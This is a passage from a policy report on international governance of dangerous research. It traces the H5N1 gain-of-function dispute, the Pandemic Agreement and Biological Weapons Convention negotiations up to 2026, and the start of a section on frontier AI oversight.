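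Most of both camps oppose deployment for now, and McLaren and Corry see a possible bargain in this shared position. A moratorium on development and deployment might make research safer to support, because it would reduce the fear that experiments lead directly to deployment. African governments would want the text to recognise their call for non-use, and the United States would have to accept limits it resisted in 2019 and 2024. The next session of the Environment Assembly opens on 6 December 2027, and the assembly has urged governments to submit drafts at least ten weeks earlier, by late September.

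## Bird flu experiments and the split between health and weapons bodies, 2011 to 2019

Scientists had finished the disputed bird flu experiments before most governments heard of them, whereas governments have argued about solar geoengineering before anyone has deployed it. In 2011 two laboratories reported that altered forms of the H5N1 influenza virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how influenza behaves in people. WHO dealt with influenza and the Biological Weapons Convention dealt with germ weapons, but neither made anyone responsible for judging research that aimed to protect health and could also start a pandemic.

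### Two papers and an advisory board

H5N1 mainly infects birds. It rarely infected people and almost never passed between them, but about 60 per cent of known patients died. Health officials feared that it might one day spread as easily as seasonal flu, but before 2011 scientists did not know whether it could adapt to spread among mammals.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, described his team's results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led a joint American and Japanese group, had reached a similar result. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

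The work raised two dangers. A laboratory worker might catch an altered virus and carry it outside, or a hostile reader might use the published methods to make one. At first the debate was almost entirely about the second.

The only official body that examined the papers that autumn was the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that had advised the US government since 2005 on biological research that others might misuse. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The members were unanimous, and they called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

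The journals were free to ignore the board's advice, and the government's lawyers concluded that the board had no authority to cut anything from a manuscript. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments of this kind, to give governments time to discuss them. The pause lasted about a year.

### What WHO could do

WHO had already published a paper on risky research in 2005, held a workshop on it in 2006 and issued guidance in 2010. The guidance included a questionnaire that health officials, laboratory managers and scientists could use to find weaknesses in their own research standards, ethics and security. Harris points out that WHO had previously written international guidelines on laboratory safety and security, but this time it left each country to decide how to supervise its research.

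On 30 December 2011 WHO said it was "deeply concerned" about the possible consequences of the H5N1 work. It said scientists should do such research only after a review of all the important risks and benefits, but it did not say who should carry out the review. Much of the statement was about how countries share virus samples. That May, WHO's members had adopted a framework under which countries share samples of dangerous influenza viruses and receive benefits in return, such as help preparing for a pandemic. Indonesia and others had complained that they supplied viruses and got too little back. Both laboratories had obtained their samples through WHO's network before the framework existed. WHO had rules on crediting the countries that supplied a virus, but none on how a laboratory could alter it.

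WHO called a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. Its 22 participants included the researchers, journal representatives and officials from countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full papers under tight security. The organisers asked participants to set aside the wider social questions and find practical answers about the viruses and the papers.

The participants rejected the American plan for partial publication, mainly because nobody could run it. The withheld details would have gone to scientists with a good reason to see them, so some organisation would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, deliver the information securely and take responsibility for leaks. The participants thought such a system might be useful one day but would need international agreement on access, governance and liability. They preferred full publication after a delay, and they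 extended the research pause until the relevant authorities had reviewed the safety conditions.

CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports in *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* that two Americans, NSABB chair Paul Keim and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, did not support full publication. Other critics said WHO had settled the outcome in advance by inviting so many influenza virologists.

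In *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, David Fidler, a law professor at Indiana University, pointed out a more basic weakness. The participants had set no end date for the delays and had not said who would take part in the next stage, what they would decide or how they would decide it.

WHO carried out part of the follow-up. In July 2012 it published *Guidance for adoption of appropriate risk control measures to conduct safe research*, which covered laboratory conditions for further work on H5N1 transmission. In March 2013 it held a larger conference on research that people might misuse. When the American debate reopened in 2014, WHO was occupied mainly with the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

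### Why the weapons convention did not apply

The Biological Weapons Convention's ban depends on purpose, and nobody seriously accused either laboratory of making a weapon. An accidental escape from a laboratory has no purpose, so the ban never applies to it. Anyone who used the published methods to make a weapon would break the ban, but the scientists who published them would not.

The convention also lacked an organisation that could take up the question informally. Its parties had tried to strengthen it, agreeing in 1991 to study ways of checking compliance and setting up a group in 1994 to negotiate a binding protocol. According to Harris, the European Union and moderate non-aligned countries wanted governments to declare relevant facilities and accept inspections. China and more radical non-aligned states wanted technical aid and an end to export controls. Russia tried to narrow what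 the convention prohibited.

President Clinton's White House favoured binding measures to make cheating riskier, while several departments wanted to protect biodefence work and the drug industry from intrusive inspection. The Bush administration, whose officials generally disliked arms control, rejected the draft in July 2001. The parties then agreed to an American alternative, short annual meetings to exchange information. More than a decade later, these meetings had produced few tangible results.

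The protocol would probably not have stopped the H5N1 experiments. An inspector visiting Rotterdam would have found a well-run influenza laboratory whose public health purpose nobody doubted. But the protocol might have given the Biological Weapons Convention a permanent technical staff. The convention has a support unit of three, and Rhodes and Kemp find that its capacity to follow advances in science is extremely limited. The much larger chemical weapons organisation has a scientific advisory board. Research institutions and academies do some of that work for the convention, but without a board's official standing.

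The convention's parties could still discuss the subject. At their experts' meeting in August 2015, the Netherlands organised or co-hosted three side events on safeguarding the life sciences. These events were outside the formal agenda and could not produce decisions.

### The American reversal

In late March 2012 the NSABB met again to consider revised versions of both papers. The scientists had presented new data and clarifications at the WHO meeting, and the board heard a classified security briefing. It now voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further scientific review.

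The majority concluded that the revised papers would not directly help anyone cause harm in the near term. The altered viruses did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread between ferrets through the air. The majority also thought the findings might help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. They worried that other countries would resent the United States for withholding information useful to public health and might be less willing to cooperate.

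The WHO meeting in Geneva had some influence on a decision that WHO had no power to make, because the discussion led the researchers to clarify their papers. The meeting did not settle who should decide in future cases. The NSABB asked the US government to develop international policies, and it wanted reviewers to examine such projects before the experiments were complete.

The US government announced such a review system that same week. It covered 15 agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and seven kinds of experiment, such as those that make an agent more transmissible. A funding agency could change a project's design, require stricter safety measures or withdraw its funding. The system applied only to research that the government funded or conducted.

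In April 2012 the government also rewrote the NSABB's charter. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) records that the new version dropped the board's task of reviewing specific experiments that raised new problems. The board was the only body to have examined the H5N1 papers before the WHO meeting, and it no longer had a standing mandate to examine similar papers.

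### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also wanted a say over Fouchier's paper, but it had no law for reviewing scientific publications and could only use export controls. European Union rules require a licence to export certain goods and technical information that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. If the government counted the manuscript as such information, sending it to Science in the United States was an export that required a licence.

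The rules exempt basic research. Fouchier argued that his work qualified and at first refused to apply for a licence. On 23 April 2012 the Dutch government held a meeting on the risks and benefits. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reports that the government invited representatives of WHO, the European Commission and the Biological Weapons Convention. They could give their views, but a Dutch official said his government would make the decision. Fouchier faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he published without permission. He applied under protest, and CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 27 April that he had his licence. Science published the paper in June.

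Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the principle. On 20 September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, relying partly on Security Council Resolution 1540 on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. On 15 July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment without deciding whether it had been right. The appeal court held that the centre had no case because it had received the licence it applied for.

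The judges therefore never settled whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence for a scientific paper. In a 2015 interview in Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, said he thought most Dutch scientists still believed they needed a licence. It was unclear whether the rule covered a paper in a Dutch journal that foreigners could read online, or a talk at a foreign conference, such as the one Fouchier had already given in Malta.

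Export control was a poor substitute for an international owner. It applied only after the scientists had finished their work, and it governed where the information went, regardless of whether the laboratory was safe. The Dutch code of conduct, adopted in 2007, covered the research itself, but it was meant to make scientists think and did not determine whether particular experiments were acceptable. Fouchier had sat on its advisory board and believed that his project complied.

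The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed an independent commission that scientists could consult from the funding stage onwards. The government refused in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices were part of the government and that the problem was wider than exports.

Governments also discussed the case in the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. The group's lists cover dangerous microbes and the technology for handling them, but its guidance exempts basic research and information already in the public domain. The members' commitments are not legally binding, so each government decides how to apply them.

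### Estimating the chance of an accident

In the summer of 2014 several American government laboratories reported serious safety failures with dangerous microbes. The failures were unrelated to the H5N1 experiments, but they shifted attention from terrorism to accidents. In October the White House stopped new funding for work that could make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily.

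Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a health security centre in Baltimore, supported the pause. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they calculated the risk using two sets of records from American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment.

| | Laboratories registered to hold dangerous agents | NIH infectious-disease laboratories |
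|---|---|---|
| Accidental infections | 4 in about 2,044 laboratory-years | 3 in 634,500 hours of work |
| Chance of an infection | 0.2% per laboratory-year | 1% per full-time worker per year |
| Chance that it spreads worldwide | 5–60% | 5–60% |
| Chance of causing a pandemic | 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year | 0.05–0.6% per worker per year |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year | 10,000 to over 10 million per worker per year |

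The last row also requires an estimate of how many people a pandemic would kill. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that it would infect 24 to 38 per cent of seven billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected. They report 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but multiplying their assumptions gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million looks like a mistake, since an expected toll of 2,000 fits only the 17 million figure.

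They offered this as an illustration and listed reasons it might be wrong. Laboratories doing such work usually have stricter precautions than the standard level, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the first set of records includes years from laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look lower, and laboratories in some countries may be less careful than American ones.

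Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, answered that averages from ordinary laboratories were a poor guide to the risk in his own. He put the chance of an infection there below one in ten million per worker per year. He also assumed that an infected worker would have been vaccinated, would be taking antiviral drugs and would go into quarantine. He therefore expected such work to cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. He added that no laboratory had confirmed an accidental influenza infection or release in decades.

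Fouchier's estimate of the infection risk was about a hundred thousand times lower than the NIH figure. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that a record without infections could not support such a low estimate. If the chance of an infection is p per worker-year, the chance of n worker-years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. Such a record is therefore compatible with any risk up to about 3/n per worker-year. Observation alone could support Fouchier's estimate only after some 30 million worker-years without an infection.

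Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that the registered American laboratories had reported no accidental viral infections between 2004 and 2010. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had been free of them, the rule would give an upper limit of about 0.15 per cent, not far below their original estimate of 0.2 per cent, though the true rate could be much lower. They added that workers had caught infections in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories commonly failed to report such cases.

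Fouchier's estimate depended on how much each precaution reduced the risk, and he had little direct evidence for those reductions. His opponents could show that his certainty was unjustified, but not what the risk in Rotterdam was. That spring the analyst Lynn Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time*, called for an indefinite international pause until the work was restricted to a few specially protected laboratories. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, objected that Klotz had not justified his own adjustments for the safety measures in place.

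The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The experts at WHO's meeting thought the findings would improve surveillance of wild viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the same genetic change could have different effects in different strains, so lists of warning signs were unreliable. Some countries had been stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and they saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparations. They thought the benefits should be compared with what the same money could achieve elsewhere in influenza research.

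### The American pause and its replacement

The funding pause affected fewer projects than one might expect from the debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) counts 18 letters that the NIH infectious-disease institute sent to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause might cover. The NSABB advised on a permanent policy in May 2016, after two international symposia.

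In January 2017 the White House recommended that agencies review such projects before funding them. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted a review procedure that December, and NIH lifted the pause. The procedure covers proposals likely to create, transfer or use pathogens that scientists have made more capable of causing a pandemic. By early 2019 the department had cleared new H5N1 work by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups but had not published its reviews.

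No other American agency adopted a procedure under the 2017 guidance. The guidance also did not apply to privately funded work, which makes up an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens, or to foreign laboratories without American grants. NIH could influence the work in Rotterdam because it was funding it, but a laboratory with the same plans and a different sponsor had to follow only its own government's rules.

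### The functions that nobody performed

The National Academies concluded in 2017 that there was "no single international institution with the mandate or capacity" to oversee this kind of research. WHO came closest. It spent two days assessing the H5N1 results, gave advice on laboratory safety, and would have led the response if a virus had escaped. Foreign donors paid for better laboratories and stronger security in many countries, but spent far less on training scientists to recognise risky research or on helping governments write policies.

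No international body was responsible for approving experiments, or even for receiving notice of planned ones. None collected reports of laboratory infections from every country, though such reports might have narrowed the gap between Fouchier's estimate and his critics'. The Resolution 1540 committee had given research little attention. In December 2016 the Security Council encouraged states to control access to sensitive information "as appropriate", which left the decision to them.

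WHO's first guidance came out in 2010, a year before the Malta conference. If the mousepox paper of 2001 counts as the warning, the guidance came nine years later. Governments had still adopted no binding international rule on such experiments by the end of 2019. Neither of the altered H5N1 viruses is known to have escaped, so governments never faced the pressure that led them to turn the IAEA's guidelines into treaties after Chernobyl. A binding rule would also have limited research that many of their own scientists considered valuable.

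## Gain-of-function research after Covid-19, 2020 to 2026

Covid-19 gave governments a shock that the argument over the H5N1 experiments had not. Nobody has established how the virus first reached people. Many scientists think it came from animals on sale at a market in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors identified the first cases. Others suspect an accident at a Wuhan laboratory that studied related viruses. In June 2025 an expert group advising WHO found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied information the group had asked for. American intelligence agencies disagree with one another, and most hold their views with low confidence.

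A laboratory accident could start a pandemic even if Covid-19 did not begin with one, so the case for making some organization responsible for risky experiments did not depend on settling the origin of Covid-19. But the dispute over the origin probably made diplomacy harder, because any new rule on laboratory accidents could look like a judgment that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

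### WHO's voluntary framework

In September 2022 WHO published a global framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It brought together three subjects that governments often handle separately: preventing accidents, securing microbes against theft, and overseeing research that others might misuse. WHO's 2010 guidance had mostly helped institutions find their own weaknesses. The new framework also suggested tasks for governments, funders and publishers, and recommended considering risk at every stage of a project, from proposal to publication.

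The framework is not binding, and countries do not have to tell WHO whether they use it. In 2024 the World Health Assembly passed a resolution on managing biological risks in laboratories that updated one from 2005. The new resolution urged governments to strengthen national rules and training and asked WHO to help. But many of the laboratories that handle dangerous microbes belong to universities, companies, armies or agriculture departments, not to the health ministries that sit in the assembly.

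### How the laboratory clause shrank

Governments were also negotiating a binding Pandemic Agreement, and its first full draft went much further. The text, which WHO circulated on 1 February 2023, would have required each party to apply international standards for "oversight of and reporting on" laboratories that genetically alter organisms to make them more harmful and more transmissible. No earlier negotiating text for a global health treaty is known to have singled out gain-of-function research in this way.

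The clause was weaker than it looked because it did not specify who would receive the reports, applied only "as applicable", and warned against unnecessary administrative hurdles for research. It also covered work to increase an organism's "pathogenicity and transmissibility". Read literally, this meant an experiment had to aim at both, so a scientist who wanted only to make a lethal virus spread more easily, which was roughly the aim of the H5N1 experiments, could have argued that the clause did not apply.

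The draft that WHO issued on 30 October 2023 no longer contained the clause, and it is unclear who asked for its removal. A general duty on laboratory safety replaced it, and later drafts softened that duty too.

| Draft | What each country would do about laboratories | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Apply standards for overseeing, and reporting on, laboratories that make organisms more harmful and transmissible | Prevent accidental release |
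| October 2023 | Strengthen safety and security, including training and control of access to sensitive sites | Prevent accidental exposure, misuse or release |
| March 2024 | Strengthen biosafety and risk management, taking its own capacities into account | The same |
| February 2025 | Include laboratory risk management in its prevention plans or programmes, if resources allow | The same |
| May 2025 (final) | The same | None |

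The revised draft of 7 March 2024 (WHO, 2024) no longer mentioned access to sensitive sites. The negotiating text of 6 February 2025 (WHO, 2025) still referred to research facilities and to "accidental exposure, misuse or inadvertent release", but both references were gone three months later. Article 4 of the final agreement (WHO, 2025) requires plans that cover "laboratory biological risk management", including training and safe transport, in line with the national and international rules that already apply.

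Article 9 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, on research, commits the parties to promoting investment in studies of how new diseases emerge. It requires only that innovative research respect existing safety obligations, and few international obligations cover gain-of-function work. A government can therefore comply without reviewing any experiments.

The final text improved on the drafts in one respect. Under it, the conference of the parties "shall" develop and adopt non-binding guidelines on prevention as necessary, whereas under the February version it "may" adopt them. The parties could use this power to write guidance on dangerous experiments without amending the treaty.

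### Waiting for an annex

WHO's members approved the agreement in committee by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the assembly adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025. No country can sign or ratify it yet, because the adopting resolution opens it for signature only after the assembly approves an annex on sharing dangerous microbes and the benefits that come from them.

The annex would set up a system for countries to quickly share samples and genetic sequences of microbes that might cause a pandemic. In return, participating drug companies would give WHO access to some of the vaccines, treatments and tests they develop. Negotiators had until May 2026 to finish the annex, but that month they asked for more time. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reproduces WHO's statement that countries need the annex before they can sign and ratify the agreement.

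Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes the main disagreement after the July round. Developed countries wanted scientists and companies to have anonymous access to the sequences. Developing countries feared that nobody could then trace a vaccine to its source sample, and that they would share their microbes with no guarantee of getting the resulting products. Indonesia had raised the same complaint about influenza samples before 2011.

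Governments had held nine rounds of talks by mid-November 2026 without reaching a deal, and news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports that more will follow in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications. If countries ratify it as quickly as they did the High Seas Treaty, it will enter into force in late 2029, 28 years after the mousepox paper.

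The annex may add to the laboratory risk, since it is meant to send samples of dangerous microbes to more laboratories. Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* reports warnings that the draft could increase global risks unless negotiators add strong safety rules. Negotiators have spent most of their effort on who gets the vaccines.

### The United States leaves WHO

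On 20 January 2025, President Trump gave notice that the United States would leave WHO and ordered American officials to stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. That July, his administration rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, arguing that they threatened national sovereignty. The withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026.

When the United States withdrew, WHO lost its largest government donor and much expert help, though it had never been able to forbid an experiment in an American laboratory. The withdrawal also means that the Pandemic Agreement is unlikely to bind the United States, which has probably paid for more of this research, at home and abroad, than any other country. If the conference of the parties ever writes guidance on dangerous experiments, American officials will have no vote on it and less reason to follow it.

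The United States is still a party to the Biological Weapons Convention and one of its three depositaries, the governments that formally look after the treaty. Of the two bodies closest to the hazard, only the convention now includes China, Russia and the United States.

### What the weapons convention's parties are negotiating

At their review conference in late 2022, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, their first serious attempt to do so since the protocol collapsed in 2001. Any party can take part, and decisions need consensus. The group had 60 days of meetings over four years to cover seven subjects, including scientific developments, cooperation and aid, and compliance. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the convention's meetings for a network of campaign and research groups, gives a detailed account of the group's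 work in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

The draft would create two permanent mechanisms. In the science mechanism, a Review Group would examine new research and report to the parties every year, with a compilation every five years for each review conference. A committee of appointed members would handle the reports, and temporary groups could study particular topics. The experts would serve in a personal capacity and declare conflicts of interest. Delegates could not agree on what should happen to an expert who hid a conflict.

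The cooperation mechanism would use money from a voluntary trust fund to help countries that want training, equipment or other support for peaceful biology. It matters most to developing countries. The parties treat the two mechanisms as a pair and have even reordered paragraphs so that they match.

The draft would not yet create a permanent compliance mechanism. It proposes another open-ended working group to discuss what verification might cover and whether it should be legally binding. Some states insist that every verification measure be binding, while others would accept a mix of binding and non-binding measures.

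The science mechanism would give the convention its first standing group responsible for noticing experiments like those of 2011. The group could assess such experiments and describe the danger to governments, but it could not approve, delay or stop them. Verification would probably not provide that power either, because in August 2026 the negotiators settled much of the wording on it by borrowing from Article I of the convention, which bans only work that lacks a peaceful purpose.

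### One objection in December 2024

The working group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, wanted to set up the two mechanisms without waiting for an agreement on verification. At the December 2024 session, he proposed that the group recommend a special conference, which could set them up in 2025.

On the evening before the last day, Russia objected in a closed meeting. *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (Guthrie, 2024) reports that the dispute was over whether a paragraph of the 2022 mandate applied to the two mechanisms. Russia read it to mean that the group had to finish every subject before the parties could create either one. The Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference said the text did not mean this. By custom, delegates do not name a state that objects in informal talks, and the UN's record, the UNODA yearbook, mentions only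 "one State party".

The next morning Meyer, the chair, gave a speech that Guthrie (2024), in *Fifth Session closure*, calls the most furious he had seen in international diplomacy. Meyer apologised for having thought the devil was only in the details, when it had found its way into the room. The session closed without adopting even a procedural report.

Russia's position had some logic, because a government that cares most about binding verification, or about lifting export controls, loses bargaining power once other countries have the science body they wanted. Iran had warned at the same session that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. The high seas negotiators also negotiated a package, but they could hold a vote if they failed to reach consensus.

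The weapons convention's rules also allow votes. France prepared a declaration that states could sign to call for a special conference, and the depositaries accepted that a majority of the parties could demand one. But the parties have never voted on anything, and most do not want to start because they might be in the minority later. No special conference took place in 2025.

### From half a text to most of one

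The group did not finish by the end of 2025, as the review conference had encouraged it to do. When its December session closed, delegates were on page 21 of a 29-page draft and had agreed on about half of it. Guthrie (2025), in *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, complains that Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation supported it. The convention's annual meetings could not take over the work. Russia has blocked their rules of procedure since 2022 in a dispute about observers, so the parties use the meetings only to schedule the next year's sessions.

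An extra session in February 2026 raised the share of text with formal or informal agreement from about 60 to 75 per cent (Guthrie 2026, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*). By the end of the August session, the share was 93.5 per cent.

These percentages make the negotiations look closer to agreement than they are. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional and lapses if the parties do not adopt the whole text, and the remaining paragraphs are the contentious ones. On the first day of the August session, delegations publicly refused to accept several passages that their own colleagues had accepted in informal talks. They still disagreed on whether the new bodies must decide by consensus and whether annual meetings may take decisions between review conferences. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also describes a dispute over export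 restrictions in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*. Some countries see these restrictions as a barrier to peaceful science and others as a safeguard.

The negotiators even argued about a sentence on voluntary standards for scientists. China wanted the report to acknowledge the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for codes of conduct in biology, while the United States wanted to delete the reference.

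The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. The parties will then meet from 14 to 16 December to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (Guthrie, 2026) quotes the Italian diplomat's warning that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie also notes that compromises often come only in the final days. If the 2027 conference merely starts another round of preparation, the mechanisms may have to wait until the next one, in 2032. Some delegates have begun to wonder privately about moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but has even less to do with civilian research.

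### The American order of May 2025

National rules changed faster. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a stricter policy on research with dangerous pathogens, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries of concern, and in any country whose oversight the United States considered inadequate. It suspended funding for such research elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years. The order also asked for a plan to cover privately funded research, which the 2017 guidance had left out.

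The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. Meanwhile, NIH had to apply the order's definition, which covers work that could cause serious harm to society and produces any of seven listed outcomes, such as making a microbe more harmful or more transmissible. That summer, NIH ordered scientists to suspend dozens of projects, some on tuberculosis. Their colleagues protested that studying how a microbe resists drugs is ordinary medical research and has little to do with creating a pandemic.

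The order could improve oversight abroad, because foreign laboratories that want American money now have a reason to press their governments for proper oversight, much as satellite operators follow the FCC's disposal rule to serve American customers. But it could also lead laboratories to find other sponsors, which would put them beyond American influence.

That September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that reckless experiments had caused the pandemic, a claim that remains unproven. He promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with a verification system based on artificial intelligence. In Geneva the following August, American delegates questioned the words "legally binding" in the draft's passage on verification.

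### Mirror-image organisms

In December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal Science for a halt to efforts to create mirror-image bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least a decade. They feared that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might not recognise such an organism, so it could spread with little to stop it. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards creating one.

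They asked funders not to support the creation of mirror-image organisms unless strong evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. They did not want to restrict research on mirror-image molecules, which are not alive and may make useful medicines.

Existing rules fit mirror organisms even less well than they fit altered viruses. The weapons convention would ban a mirror organism made as a weapon, but making one to manufacture drugs would be a peaceful purpose. Most gain-of-function policies cover changes to microbes that already cause disease, whereas a mirror organism could start from a harmless one.

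Sceptics reply that the danger is speculative and that a broad restriction could discourage useful chemistry. Scientists who accept the warning disagree about how close to a living cell research should be allowed to get. They discussed this at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, but the conferences could not set binding rules.

Governments may find a ban on making mirror organisms easier to agree on than most prohibitions. Very few laboratories have the skills to make them, no industry depends on them, and countries would give up little today by not making them. Solar geoengineering once looked similar, but its opponents now have to argue with companies that have raised tens of millions of dollars. An early agreement on mirror organisms would therefore probably be much easier to reach than a late one.

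### A body of its own

In September 2020 Kazakhstan proposed that governments create an International Agency for Biological Safety, based on the Biological Weapons Convention and accountable to the UN Security Council. Its supporters point to the IAEA, which combines technical help with inspections. Others have tried to begin work without governments. In 2024 NTI helped launch a small organisation in Geneva that has no authority over laboratories but develops safety tools for science, beginning with ways for synthetic DNA companies to check their orders and customers.

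Virologists worry most that oversight would hinder useful research. They alter viruses to find out which wild strains threaten people and to develop vaccines and drugs, and a delay of months during an outbreak could lead to deaths. The American review procedure of 2017 exempted vaccine development for this reason. An international reviewer would probably be slower than a national one and might refuse projects for political reasons. But only a small part of virology creates microbes that could cause a pandemic, and a rule limited to that part would not affect most virologists.

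Sovereignty is the harder obstacle. Concern that inspectors might see commercial secrets or biodefence work was one reason the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001. The Pandemic Agreement states that WHO's secretariat has no power to direct national laws or policies, but the United States still left the talks. If an agency answered to the Security Council, the five permanent members, which all have advanced biological laboratories, could veto any action against themselves.

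Governments would also have to agree on what the agency regulates. The American order, the 2017 procedure and the 2023 draft clause all define the dangerous work differently. The narrower term "pathogen with pandemic potential" has no settled meaning either. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that governments were still debating its definition that September, including whether to add a list of microbes and how to treat influenza.

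Governments can start work before they have a perfect definition. They could follow the London Protocol's amendment by listing a few kinds of experiment that nearly everyone considers dangerous, then adding others later.

A body with no power to approve experiments or inspect laboratories might meet less resistance than an inspectorate. It could receive notice of the listed experiments before they start and collect anonymous reports of laboratory infections. This seems the version most likely to succeed, but the relevant clause in the Pandemic Agreement's first draft covered little more than national oversight and reporting, and negotiators dropped it within nine months.

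## Frontier AI's place among international mandates, 2019 to 2026

Gain-of-function research falls between the mandates of WHO and the Biological Weapons Convention, but both cover closely related subjects. When Rhodes and Kemp mapped the governance of catastrophic risks for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2019, they found no body whose mandate came as close to advanced AI. Their chapter reappeared in a 2024 book without updated facts, so it is a useful record of the situation before most governments took an interest in AI.

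### The map of 2019

Rhodes and Kemp called a risk globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity. They examined eight hazards: AI, asteroid impacts, climate change, solar geoengineering, nuclear war, very large volcanic eruptions, pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare, and risks that nobody has identified yet. For each, they drew a diagram of the relevant treaties and organisations, then listed what these covered and what they missed. They included networks of scientists and voluntary company schemes, because these do most of the governing in some fields. The diagrams show a representative selection of institutions.

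International coverage only loosely matched the danger. Climate change and nuclear war had many treaties, most of them weakly enforced. Very large volcanic eruptions happen perhaps once in 17,000 years, far more often than globally catastrophic asteroid impacts, but had less governance. Rhodes and Kemp found solar geoengineering and catastrophic uses of AI, among other issues, "either largely or completely neglected".

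They divided the AI hazard into cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and high-level machine intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human abilities or better. For cyberwarfare, there was a non-binding legal manual, endorsed only by NATO members, and an agreement among six other states. The treaty on conventional weapons could have covered autonomous weapons, but the great powers showed little interest.

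The development of high-level machine intelligence, the category closest to frontier AI, was "ungoverned". Companies and academics regulated themselves, but not very thoroughly. A 2017 survey that Rhodes and Kemp cite found 45 projects working towards such systems, only 15 of which did any safety research. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, hosted an annual AI summit. Lawyers could argue that its mandate extended to many AI systems, but Rhodes and Kemp thought governments were unlikely to accept that argument.

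### What governments have built since

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted general principles on AI in May 2019. In October 2023 the G7 governments followed with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for companies that build the most advanced systems. Since 2025 companies have been able to report to the OECD on how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the reports but does not check them.

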